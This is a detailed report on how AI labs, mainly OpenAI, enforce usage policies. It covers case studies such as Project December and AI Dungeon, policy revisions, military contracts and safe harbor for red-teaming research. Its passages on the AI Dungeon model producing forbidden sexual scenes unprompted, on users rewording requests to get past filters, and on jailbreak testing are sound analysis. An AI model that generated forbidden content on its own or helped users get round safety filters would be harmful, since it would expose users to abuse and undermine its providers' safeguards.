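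Customers now move up automatically as they buy more credit. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives these thresholds and monthly usage limits for its paid tiers:

| Tier | Total credit purchased | Monthly usage limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | $5 | $500 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 |

A customer on the Build tier can send 5,000 requests a minute, or 7.2 million a day, to OpenAI's most capable models, but the $500 limit may stop a large operation well before it reaches that daily total. How soon depends on the model's price. At the GPT-4 price that Musser cites from 2023, $500 would have paid for about 208,000 posts of 40 tokens, not counting the prompts. GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much, so the same money would have paid for more than 6 million. Unless OpenAI lowers the dollar limit, it will restrict misuse less as models get cheaper.

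OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service, which has more to do with keeping the servers running than with what the model writes. In 2022, OpenAI noted that rate limits meant to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their costs. Customers can now set a hard spending limit that blocks further requests once they reach it, according to OpenAI's *Production best practices*.

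The purpose of the max_tokens setting has changed in a similar way. Developers once used it to meet a safety condition. OpenAI now advises them to set it close to the reply length they expect, because a high value uses up more of their rate limit, and to lower it if they want faster replies.

The old limits on each end user have become advice. OpenAI applies its own rate limits to organisations and projects, and suggests that developers limit individual users by the day, week or month. Developers can then block anyone who exceeds the limit or have a person review the case. OpenAI also advises them to consider offering automated social media posting only to customers they trust. Its usage policies still forbid spam and deception, but they no longer single out tools that write tweets.

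## Cutting off applications after launch

A lab can shut down an application by refusing the requests it sends to the lab's model. It may do this because its monitoring flags the traffic, someone complains, or the product attracts attention and staff review it. Some developers get a warning and a chance to make changes, while others find out when their product stops working. A developer can comply, appeal or move to another model. End users have to accept whatever the developer and the lab work out, and may lose the application.

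In 2021, OpenAI used this power against one small service and threatened a much larger one with it.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built the website Project December in the summer of 2020 to let anyone chat by text with GPT-3. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation*, a Twitter follower had sent him a log-in for OpenAI's private test, which he used even though he was not supposed to have it. He later told the podcast CodeNewbie that the project had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

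For $5, a Project December user got 1,000 credits to spend on conversations with chatbots. Rohrer supplied some of the chatbots, including Samantha, a friendly character, and C41N, an evil AI character that wanted to destroy humanity. Users could create others by writing a short introduction and one sample of how the character talked. They could write anything they liked there, so Project December was the kind of open-ended chatbot that OpenAI told developers it did not allow.

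In September 2020, a Canadian writer named Joshua Barbeau used old messages from his late fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to make a chatbot that imitated her. His first conversation with it lasted ten hours. New users arrived after the Chronicle published his story on 23 July 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Within days of the Chronicle story, OpenAI told him it was concerned that people could train his chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual.

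Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI also worried about people acting on a chatbot's advice, for instance about whether to kill themselves or how to vote. It wanted him to limit what the bots could do and add automated monitoring, which by his account meant recording every conversation and flagging some. He refused because he considered this a gross violation of his users' privacy. On 1 September, after about five weeks' warning, OpenAI emailed him that it was ending his access. OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from The Register, the news site that interviewed Rohrer about the shutdown, so the details of its demands come mainly from him.

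Rohrer's privacy argument was weaker than it sounds, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI already received every message. The monitoring would mainly have let Rohrer trace a conversation to a customer and block that person. Still, a leak of stored conversations between people and simulations of their dead relatives would have done real harm.

*I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021), an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web, took OpenAI's side for a different reason. It did not object to people finding comfort in a chatbot, but argued that Rohrer was misleading the public by suggesting that GPT-3 was close to sentient. That is a fair criticism of how he described his product, but monitoring his users would not have corrected the description.

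Rohrer had already connected the site to GPT-J, an open-source competitor to GPT-3. On 3 September, two days after OpenAI's email, he announced a new "G4 engine" (Mitchell, 2022, *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*). Futurism described Samantha's remaining models as weaker and less convincing, and reported that Rohrer eventually shut the chatbot down. On 11 September he accused OpenAI of searching all customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported the accusation without confirming it. If it is true, OpenAI was also cutting off people who tried to rebuild the chatbot themselves.

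Project December continued to operate after the ban. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) listed it among companies selling grief-related AI. Customers filled out a questionnaire about a person and paid $10 for a simulated text conversation. OpenAI had stopped the service from using its model, but it had also lost any influence over the safeguards for Rohrer's customers.

### AI Dungeon

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 using GPT-2. Players typed what their character did, and the model continued the story. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. By spring 2021 the game had more than 20,000 players a day. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got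 Much Darker* (2021).

When OpenAI's new monitoring system detected sexual stories about children that April, OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* gives a different order of events, in which Latitude learned that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them, and Latitude agreed with the change.

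The two companies disagreed about how to enforce it. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence of the kind common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It believed OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter and switched it on on 26 April without telling players. But the game soon used OpenAI's filter anyway, and by early May an OpenAI spokesperson was telling Wired that Latitude had to use it.

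#### What the filter did to players

Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged right after a swear word. The filter also blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye in another of this player's stories. Other players posted scenes that the filter should have caught but missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, which would explain these mistakes, because a blocklist matches words regardless of context.

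The first version also banned players automatically, some by mistake and some over text they had not written. Players discovered that Latitude had fine-tuned its model on data that included unsafe content. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from such material. The game could therefore introduce a forbidden scene on its own and get the player banned for it.

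Latitude's staff also had to review players' stories to comply with OpenAI's rules. They stopped reading if a story seemed wrongly flagged, but if the flag looked right they might read the player's other stories too. Many players had used the game for private sexual fiction involving adults, which Latitude permitted. One player exploited a security flaw to download stories, analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Another player told Vice that the game had been an excellent therapeutic tool, and had written on Reddit about using it to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child.

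Most of the players Vice and Wired interviewed accepted that Latitude had to moderate some content, but they objected to strangers reading what they had thought was private. One player, quoted by Utah Business, also feared that the rules would keep expanding beyond the ban on sexual content about minors, which almost everyone could accept.

#### The leak

On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted roughly 100 excerpts from players' stories on the anonymous forum 4chan. According to its *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude traced the excerpts to Taskup, a contracting firm it had never used. Latitude asked OpenAI, which found that its own data-labeling vendor had been using Taskup and that a single Taskup contractor had posted the excerpts.

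The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. According to Latitude, OpenAI had supplied AI Dungeon stories for this work without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one of the players, though nobody published it. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the labelling company.

Latitude delayed telling its players about the leak because its lawyers advised it to finish reporting to data protection authorities first, and because OpenAI insisted on approving all its communications and took longer than Latitude would have liked. Latitude now considers the delay a mistake. It couldn't have warned players before the leak that outside contractors might read their stories, because it didn't know this. The incident also supports Rohrer's concern about monitoring, though it shows that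 his users' conversations may have been exposed whether or not he agreed to monitor them.

#### The August agreement

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would write the reply, so the player could continue. That month, Latitude also stopped having people read players' stories.

This was a sensible way to resolve the disagreement about adult content. OpenAI could keep its model from producing text it objected to, and Latitude could apply its own, narrower rules to the rest. Performance was slower for players when Latitude's models took over. But the arrangement protected children only as far as Latitude's rules did, since OpenAI no longer blocked flagged requests outright.

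Latitude later changed its main AI provider and redesigned the game so that it did not depend on any single one. It also stopped punishing players for what they do in private. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes software that generates several replies and shows the player one that passes a filter. The filter is meant to block content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, and players face no penalty for triggering it. This avoids most of the harm from false positives, because a player who is mistakenly blocked loses a reply instead of an account, but it also lets someone looking for a way past the filter keep trying.

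### Did publicity drive later removals?

Project December had been running for about a year when the Chronicle's article brought it to wide attention, and OpenAI objected within days. Publicity seems to have prompted the enforcement, although Rohrer had also contacted OpenAI to ask for more capacity. OpenAI credited its monitoring system with finding that AI Dungeon sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. But players had been posting about this since the game's early months, so OpenAI could have learned of it much sooner by reading their posts.

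Three later removals also involved products that had attracted a lot of attention.

In January 2024, Patrick Blumenthal, who works in venture capital, made EpsteinGPT by giving ChatGPT about 1,000 pages of newly unsealed court documents on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He used a feature that lets paying users set up and share their own versions of the chatbot. EpsteinGPT went viral. OpenAI warned him that some requests on his account had violated its policies, and a few days later stopped him from sharing the chatbot, according to the Daily Dot (2024). He was sure a person had made the decision, because a few OpenAI employees followed him online. OpenAI did not answer the Daily Dot's question about this.

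Dean.Bot was a chatbot that talked to voters as if it were Dean Phillips, who was running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips hired the startup Delphi to build the bot, which disclosed that it was an AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after a few days, in January 2024. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* called this OpenAI's first action against the use of its tools in a political campaign. OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent (Rappler). Delphi replied that it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable (NY1, 2024). It would have found out before launch under the approval system that OpenAI abandoned in 2022.

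An engineer known as sts_3d connected a motorised rifle to OpenAI's Realtime API, which handles spoken conversation, so that he could aim and fire it by voice. He had been posting videos of the gun since November 2024, but it drew wide attention only in January 2025, when he showed it working with OpenAI's model, according to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*. The gun fired only blanks and simulated lasers in his videos. Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement to a reporter that it had identified the violation itself and told the engineer to stop before the reporter got in touch.

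OpenAI's statement about the gun doesn't rule out that publicity played a part, because its staff could have seen the viral video before any journalist called. The two months of earlier videos don't show that OpenAI was slow to act, because the gun may not have been using its model until January.

Publicity probably made OpenAI act faster in some of these cases, but five famous examples can't show how it usually enforces its rules, because journalists rarely write about the removal of a product nobody has heard of. OpenAI also cuts off obscure developers. dev.ua's *OpenAI blocked the account of a Ukrainian developer* describes how Denis Kirev, who made an AI assistant for managers, found it offline one morning because OpenAI had blocked his account. AkiraBot, a spam operation that was trying to avoid attention, used OpenAI's models for several months until someone alerted the company, according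 to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI Revokes Spammers Account After 80,000 Messages Evade Detection*.

### Notice and appeal

Fast removal makes most sense when the harm is serious or the deadline is close. Dean.Bot appeared shortly before the New Hampshire primary on 23 January 2024. If OpenAI had given Delphi two weeks to respond, the bot could have kept talking to voters until after the vote. Fast removal also makes sense for a rifle controlled through a language model, because the potential harm is serious. Advance notice also gives a dishonest developer time to open other accounts.

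But developers complain about the lack of explanation as much as the speed. Blumenthal had been warned that some requests had broken the rules, but he still had to ask publicly why OpenAI had banned his chatbot. Another X user pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines prohibited naming such chatbots after public figures. If that was the reason, Blumenthal could have quickly fixed the problem by changing the name.

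A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, complained that OpenAI cuts developers off "with no information flow, no dialog" because of what their users type. The developer argued that OpenAI's model should refuse the user's request instead of OpenAI cutting off the developer. Refusals would stop a single bad request that the model recognises, but not a user who keeps rewording the request until it gets through or an application built to break the rules.

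OpenAI has a reason to withhold some details, since telling a spammer which messages got him caught would help him avoid detection. It could still tell developers which rule they had broken and whether the problem was the product itself or something a user did. Blumenthal would then have known whether to rename his chatbot or give up on it.

Blumenthal said in January 2024 that there was no appeal process. He complained on X, and OpenAI's head of developer relations replied that he had passed the matter on to the team. A developer without a following could hardly count on such a reply. OpenAI now offers an appeal, which is an improvement, but the company still judges its own decisions. Winning an appeal also does little for users who went without the service in the meantime. For a small business, a few weeks without its product could do more damage than the original violation.

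### One developer, many users

Cutting off AI Dungeon would have taken the game away from more than 20,000 daily players because of what some of them wrote. The threat alone led to a rushed filter, wrongful bans and employees reading private stories, which mostly harmed players who had followed the rules.

OpenAI could not have negotiated with thousands of players, so it negotiated with Latitude, which knew the game, could change the software for everyone at once and would lose its business if it refused. This allowed OpenAI to get a filter running in the same month that it raised the problem, and the two companies later found a better arrangement. Blocking only the offending players would have been fairer to the others, but OpenAI would have needed Latitude's help to tell players apart. Also, a model that produces forbidden scenes unprompted will keep doing so after the offenders have left.

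This suggests that the choice should depend on whether the misuse comes from the application itself or from a few of its users. Dean.Bot was built to impersonate a candidate and the sentry gun was built to aim a rifle, so cutting off each application ended the misuse and affected few legitimate users. When a few people misuse a general-purpose application, it makes more sense to block them and ask the developer to improve its safeguards, and to cut off the application only if the developer won't cooperate.

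A lab's bargaining power also depends on how badly the developer needs its model. In April 2021, OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, so Latitude accepted a deadline it thought was too short. Once Latitude had other suppliers, OpenAI could no longer shut down the game by withdrawing access. Rohrer had already connected another model when he turned down OpenAI's terms, so he could do without GPT-3.

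## From approved uses to rules for everyone

When OpenAI approved applications one by one, its written guidelines mainly helped developers guess whether it would approve an idea. Once developers could launch without approval, they had to apply the rules themselves. Between 2021 and 2026, OpenAI turned its guidelines on applications into a list of things nobody may do with any of its products, though it still approves some uses in advance.

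### Nine kinds of forbidden content

In November 2021, OpenAI listed nine kinds of content that customers could not use its API to produce: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. The older guidelines had graded products by their purpose and design, but this list applied to text from any product. Customers could not knowingly generate such text or let others, including their end users, knowingly generate it.

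OpenAI's definitions of banned content were uneven. Violent content was banned only if it promoted or glorified violence or celebrated suffering, but any depiction of self-harm was banned. Read literally, these rules allowed a novelist to write about a murder but not a suicide. OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it planned to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved.

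Other categories depended on facts outside the text. OpenAI defined spam as unsolicited bulk content, but an advertising email looks the same whether it goes to one customer who asked for it or to a million people who didn't.

### One policy for products and text

Labs could agree that providers should publish usage rules even when they disagreed about which applications needed approval. In June 2022, OpenAI still reviewed every application, while AI21 reviewed only the larger ones. That month the two companies and Cohere issued joint best practices for deploying language models. The practices recommended that providers publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faked grassroots support), according to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

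In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules on applications with its rules on content. The new policy applied to everyone who used its models, tools or services. A single list now included both kinds of text, such as malware and hateful content, and whole lines of business, such as dating apps and lobbying. OpenAI wrote that it might ask customers who broke the rules to make changes, and might suspend or close their accounts after repeated or serious violations.

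Some of the conditions that reviewers used to set survived as standing requirements:

- Consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limits.
- Chatbots had to tell people that they were talking to an AI system.
- A product that simulated a real person needed that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots that depicted historical public figures were exempt.

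These requirements were cruder than a reviewer's conditions, because OpenAI could no longer ask one developer to add a log-in page and another to shorten replies. But they were easier to follow, because developers could check for a label themselves. The rule on simulated people would also have helped someone like Joshua Barbeau, who could have met it by labeling the chatbot version of his late fiancée.

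### The January 2024 rewrite

OpenAI rewrote the policy again on 10 January 2024 and sorted its rules into three lists, as Bai (2024) describes in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. The first applied to everyone. The second barred people who built on OpenAI's models from, for example, asking end users for sensitive identifiers or making products aimed at children under 13. The third covered the GPT Store, where people share their own versions of ChatGPT, and barred romantic companions and profanity in a chatbot's name.

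OpenAI's removal of its explicit ban on military use drew attention. Until that day, the company had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text barred users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had not announced the removal.

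OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that nobody, including a military, was allowed to use its technology to develop weapons or injure people. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and needed a policy that allowed it to discuss them.

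Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much military activity is lawful. She argued that language models are too biased and inaccurate for war, and that using them in it would probably kill more civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, thought the narrower wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons. She considered that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

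Felix's second email largely confirms the critics' reading, because OpenAI would not have needed to drop the military ban if it had only wanted a clearer document. The ban may not have restrained much, though. OpenAI had refused in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it, and The Intercept found custom chatbots that suggested American military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, which the old rule, taken literally, also prohibited.

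### One set of rules for every product

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one policy for all its products. It grouped the prohibitions under four aims: protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping minors safe and "empowering" people. The last aim includes bans on fraud, cheating in education and election interference. The new policy omitted the 2023 requirements on disclaimers and labels.

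The policy also dropped the general ban on adult content. Its rules on sexual material covered sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and anything that sexualises minors or exposes them to sexual material. OpenAI had suggested in 2021 that it would allow more once it could tell which uses were harmful, and it now did so, at least in its written policy.

OpenAI published its current usage policy in October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. Some seemingly small changes affect who has to comply. In 2025, OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. It now bans building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about her own lease is clearly not breaking the rule. The 2025 policy also required human review before anyone automated high-stakes decisions in areas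 such as housing, credit and migration. The new policy adds actions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. This closes a gap for AI agents, which can carry out decisions as well as make them.

OpenAI also expanded its rules on training other models. Customers may not use its models to produce training data, training tasks, scores or corrections for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own, even if someone else does the training. They may use OpenAI's models to evaluate and benchmark other models. OpenAI's reason is that a model trained on another model's outputs can gain its abilities without its safeguards. That can happen, but the rule covers only substitutes for OpenAI's products, so it also protects the company from competitors. In Klyman's study of 30 developers' policies, 16 banned customers from building a competing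 service.

### How the rule on political campaigning changed

OpenAI has restricted political campaigning in every version since 2021, but what it means by that has changed a great deal.

| Version | What OpenAI ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| November 2021 | Content that attempts to influence the political process or is for campaigning |
| February 2023 | Political campaigning or lobbying |
| March 2023 | Campaign material in high volumes or aimed at particular groups, campaign chatbots, and products for campaigning or lobbying, with an exception for grassroots advocacy |
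| January 2024 | Campaigning or lobbying, including material personalised to or targeted at specific demographics |
| October 2025 | Campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, and demobilisation (discouraging people from taking part) |
| November 2026 | The same list, with campaigning defined as messages produced or distributed at scale |

The rule's 2021 wording would have covered even a single letter to a newspaper. OpenAI narrowed it in early 2023, after a question from The New York Times. A forum post titled *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products* quotes Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team, who told the Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." The poster was still confused, because a separate OpenAI policy on publishing seemed to forbid campaign content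 altogether.

The details of the March version come from Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* and Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. The Semafor story is about FiscalNote, a Washington company whose plan to use ChatGPT in politics conflicted with the ban. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for March, so customers could not rely on it to learn of every change.

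In January 2024, OpenAI said it barred campaign applications because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion. It suspended the developer of Dean.Bot under this rule that month. Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* still found it easy to get personalised campaign ads from ChatGPT.

OpenAI now gives a different reason for limiting campaign uses, which is to allow the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets a campaign use OpenAI's models to summarise polls, plan events, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech for a person to deliver. The campaign may not use them to create emails, texts or personalised ads at scale, choose which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages written for different groups of voters aren't acceptable even if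 a person checks them. In 2021, a human check was one of the safeguards that could help an application get approved.

The focus on scale makes sense, because a campaign could always pay someone to write one good speech, but writing a different message for every voter used to be impractical. But the rule depends on what the customer does with the text, which OpenAI often cannot see. The same paragraph could go into a speech or an email to 100,000 people. The page is also unclear about small cases. OpenAI defines campaigning by scale and applies the rule to all users, but lists creating "posts" and "comments" among the prohibited examples. A volunteer who wants help with one Facebook post can't tell whether it is allowed.

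### Uses that still need approval

OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Three years earlier, OpenAI had stopped asking ordinary developers to register, but it still required these customers to get approval first. The November 2026 version extends this requirement to law enforcement and to platforms that resell direct access to OpenAI's models.

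The new version also describes how OpenAI can exempt a customer from other rules. OpenAI considers who the customer is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and the exemption covers only that customer and that use. This process is close to what OpenAI's reviewers did in 2021, except that most customers never go through it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published in July, introduced the principles behind these decisions. OpenAI will not support three kinds of use:

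- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- evasion of legal obligations or oversight

OpenAI expects to work mainly with the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough to qualify. It does not rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, though it gives closer scrutiny to systems that perform critical targeting functions. A person does not have to approve every action a system takes, as long as people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits.

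So the weapons ban applies differently to different customers. The engineer who connected a rifle to OpenAI's model lost his access, while a defence ministry can ask for permission to use the model in a targeting system. There is a reasonable case for this, because armed forces in democracies answer to courts and legislatures in a way that hobbyists do not. But outsiders can no longer learn everything OpenAI allows from its public policy.

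OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which each decision sets a precedent for later ones. It has promised to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but has not promised to publish them. Developers in 2021 could not see past decisions either.

#### The contract with the Department of War

OpenAI's largest test of these limits is an agreement it announced in early 2026 with the US Department of War (the Defense Department's current name). In its July post, OpenAI summarised the contract's restrictions as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

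The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower. It lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules.

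Those clauses mostly hold the customer to rules written by the customer or its government. If the Department stopped requiring human control for some weapon, and no law required it, this sentence would no longer forbid the use. Because the contract also cites a Department directive on autonomous systems by its date, January 2023, OpenAI may have grounds to object if the Department later loosens its rules.

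Each side has a serious argument. A government can argue that elected officials and the law should decide how a country defends itself, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that the democratic process should settle many of these questions and that companies should inform the decisions but not make them alone. Critics of the 2024 rewrite would answer that the law permits many military activities that an unreliable model could make worse.

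Enforcement is harder still. OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its view of how officials use the model may be limited. It therefore wants government overseers to have access, with audit logs or software that detects misuse as backup where the risk justifies it. When it announced the contract, it criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and argued that its own approach offered better protection. The criticism is fair, since a lab that cannot see the traffic cannot know whether a customer has broken its policies. But it also applies to parts of OpenAI's contract, which OpenAI can enforce only if it learns of a breach.

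### How labs' policies compare

For the study mentioned above, Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and recorded which of 127 prohibited uses each developer named explicitly. Anthropic named the most, 69, followed by OpenAI and Cohere with 46 each and Meta with 44. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. The table shows how some of the largest American developers treated three subjects.

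| Developer | Political campaigning | Weapons | Legal and financial advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Prohibited | Prohibited | Restricted |
| OpenAI | Prohibited | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Google | Not named | Not named | Restricted |
| Meta | Not named | Prohibited | Restricted |
| xAI (Grok-1) | No policy | No policy | No policy |

xAI had published the weights of its model Grok-1 under a standard software licence with no rules on use. Only nine of the 30 developers named political content, all of them startups by Klyman's description, and Amazon, like Google and Meta, did not. Google did prohibit tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

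A policy that lists more prohibited uses is not necessarily stricter. All 30 developers banned illegal content, so a short policy can cover fraud without mentioning it. The same ban covers child sexual abuse material, but a developer has to name misinformation to prohibit it, because most misinformation is legal. Klyman found that more policies named misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material or other harm to children (21). Because of this legal difference, the counts don't really support Klyman's suggestion that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm.

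The form of a policy can matter more than its length. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI host their models and can close a user's account. Meta put its rules into the licence for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download and run without Meta seeing how they were used. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, so a court might not enforce such a licence. He still expects companies to comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk. Llama 2's licence also made users responsible for legal claims against Meta arising from their use of the model.

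Differences between policies also cause trouble for cloud companies that sell several labs' models. Klyman compared policies on 127 prohibited uses, counting two policies as agreeing when both named a use or both left it out. Anthropic's policy agreed with that of each other developer he listed on Amazon's cloud service on less than 60% of the uses. To enforce every policy faithfully, Amazon would need different rules and checks for each model. It could instead apply the strictest rule to every model, but then customers would lose uses that most of the labs allow. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were enforcing other developers' policies.

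When Klyman wrote, few laws specified which uses developers had to ban or how to enforce the bans. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their acceptable use policies, but did not tell them which uses to ban or require them to enforce the bans. China, by contrast, listed 31 risks that developers had to prohibit, including subverting state power, and required providers to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions or suspensions. Baidu and DeepSeek copied parts of that list into their user agreements.

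### What labs disclose about enforcement

Klyman concluded that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely explain how they enforce it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven companies and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced a policy. It found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, though Patrick Blumenthal, an affected user, had complained two months earlier that OpenAI had none.

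They also cited a 2023 audit in which companies met, on average, only a quarter of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. Without enforcement figures, outsiders can't tell how many accounts a lab has suspended for political campaigning, or how many of those suspensions were mistakes.

Public scoring has had some effect on what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that researchers first scored ten companies on 100 measures of openness in October 2023. For the second edition, 14 companies submitted reports, and some disclosed information they had not published before. The improvement did not last, and Stanford HAI titled its summary of the 2025 edition *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, now also tracks whether 13 providers report incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation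 model impacts released* (2026).

### Testing without permission

Outside researchers could fill some of this gap by checking whether a lab's safeguards work. But to find out whether a model will write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware, which breaks the usage policy. Since at least October 2025, OpenAI has explicitly banned "unsolicited safety testing" alongside "circumventing our safeguards". The policy doesn't define either phrase. On a broad reading, "unsolicited safety testing" would cover an academic who tries 50 harmful prompts and reports the results to OpenAI.

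One reason for such a rule is that a tester's requests can look exactly like an attacker's, and anyone caught trying to get malware could claim to be doing research. Another is that a published jailbreak can help attackers until the lab fixes it. But honest researchers have more to lose from the rule than attackers do, because they work under their own names and need their accounts for other projects.

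Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Longpre's group also reported, from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, that people avoided the most sensitive tests or shared their findings only with personal contacts. They acknowledged that their sample was imperfect because it left out anyone who had been scared off entirely.

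They proposed that labs make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. To qualify, a researcher would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or looking at their data. The lab could not be the sole judge of good faith, so a researcher could defend their conduct in court. Researchers could still face criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

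The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and give them access through keys the lab can trace. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by the people it approves. Labs could instead offer an open appeals process and restore the accounts of researchers they had wrongly suspended.

Labs would give up little by making the legal promise, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. An attacker who hides his identity is not worried about being sued. Protecting accounts is harder because the lab has to decide whether to block someone while the requests are arriving, before it knows what the person will do with the answers. Vetting by universities would solve much of this, but it would leave out independent testers such as the artist Midjourney suspended, unless some organisation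 agreed to vouch for them.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if researchers properly disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, such as looking for ways to get into other people's accounts, and kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Stanford HAI's later brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found that few companies gave good-faith researchers concrete protection.

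In 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, offered labs a ready-made framework. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI research, including safety research, and to support researchers if someone else does. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for its article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic's own disclosure policy required researchers to notify the company before making a flaw public. OpenAI ran a network of outside testers chosen by application. It commissioned their tests and decided who worked on what, and some members contributed as little as five to ten hours a year.

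## How classifiers screen prompts and replies

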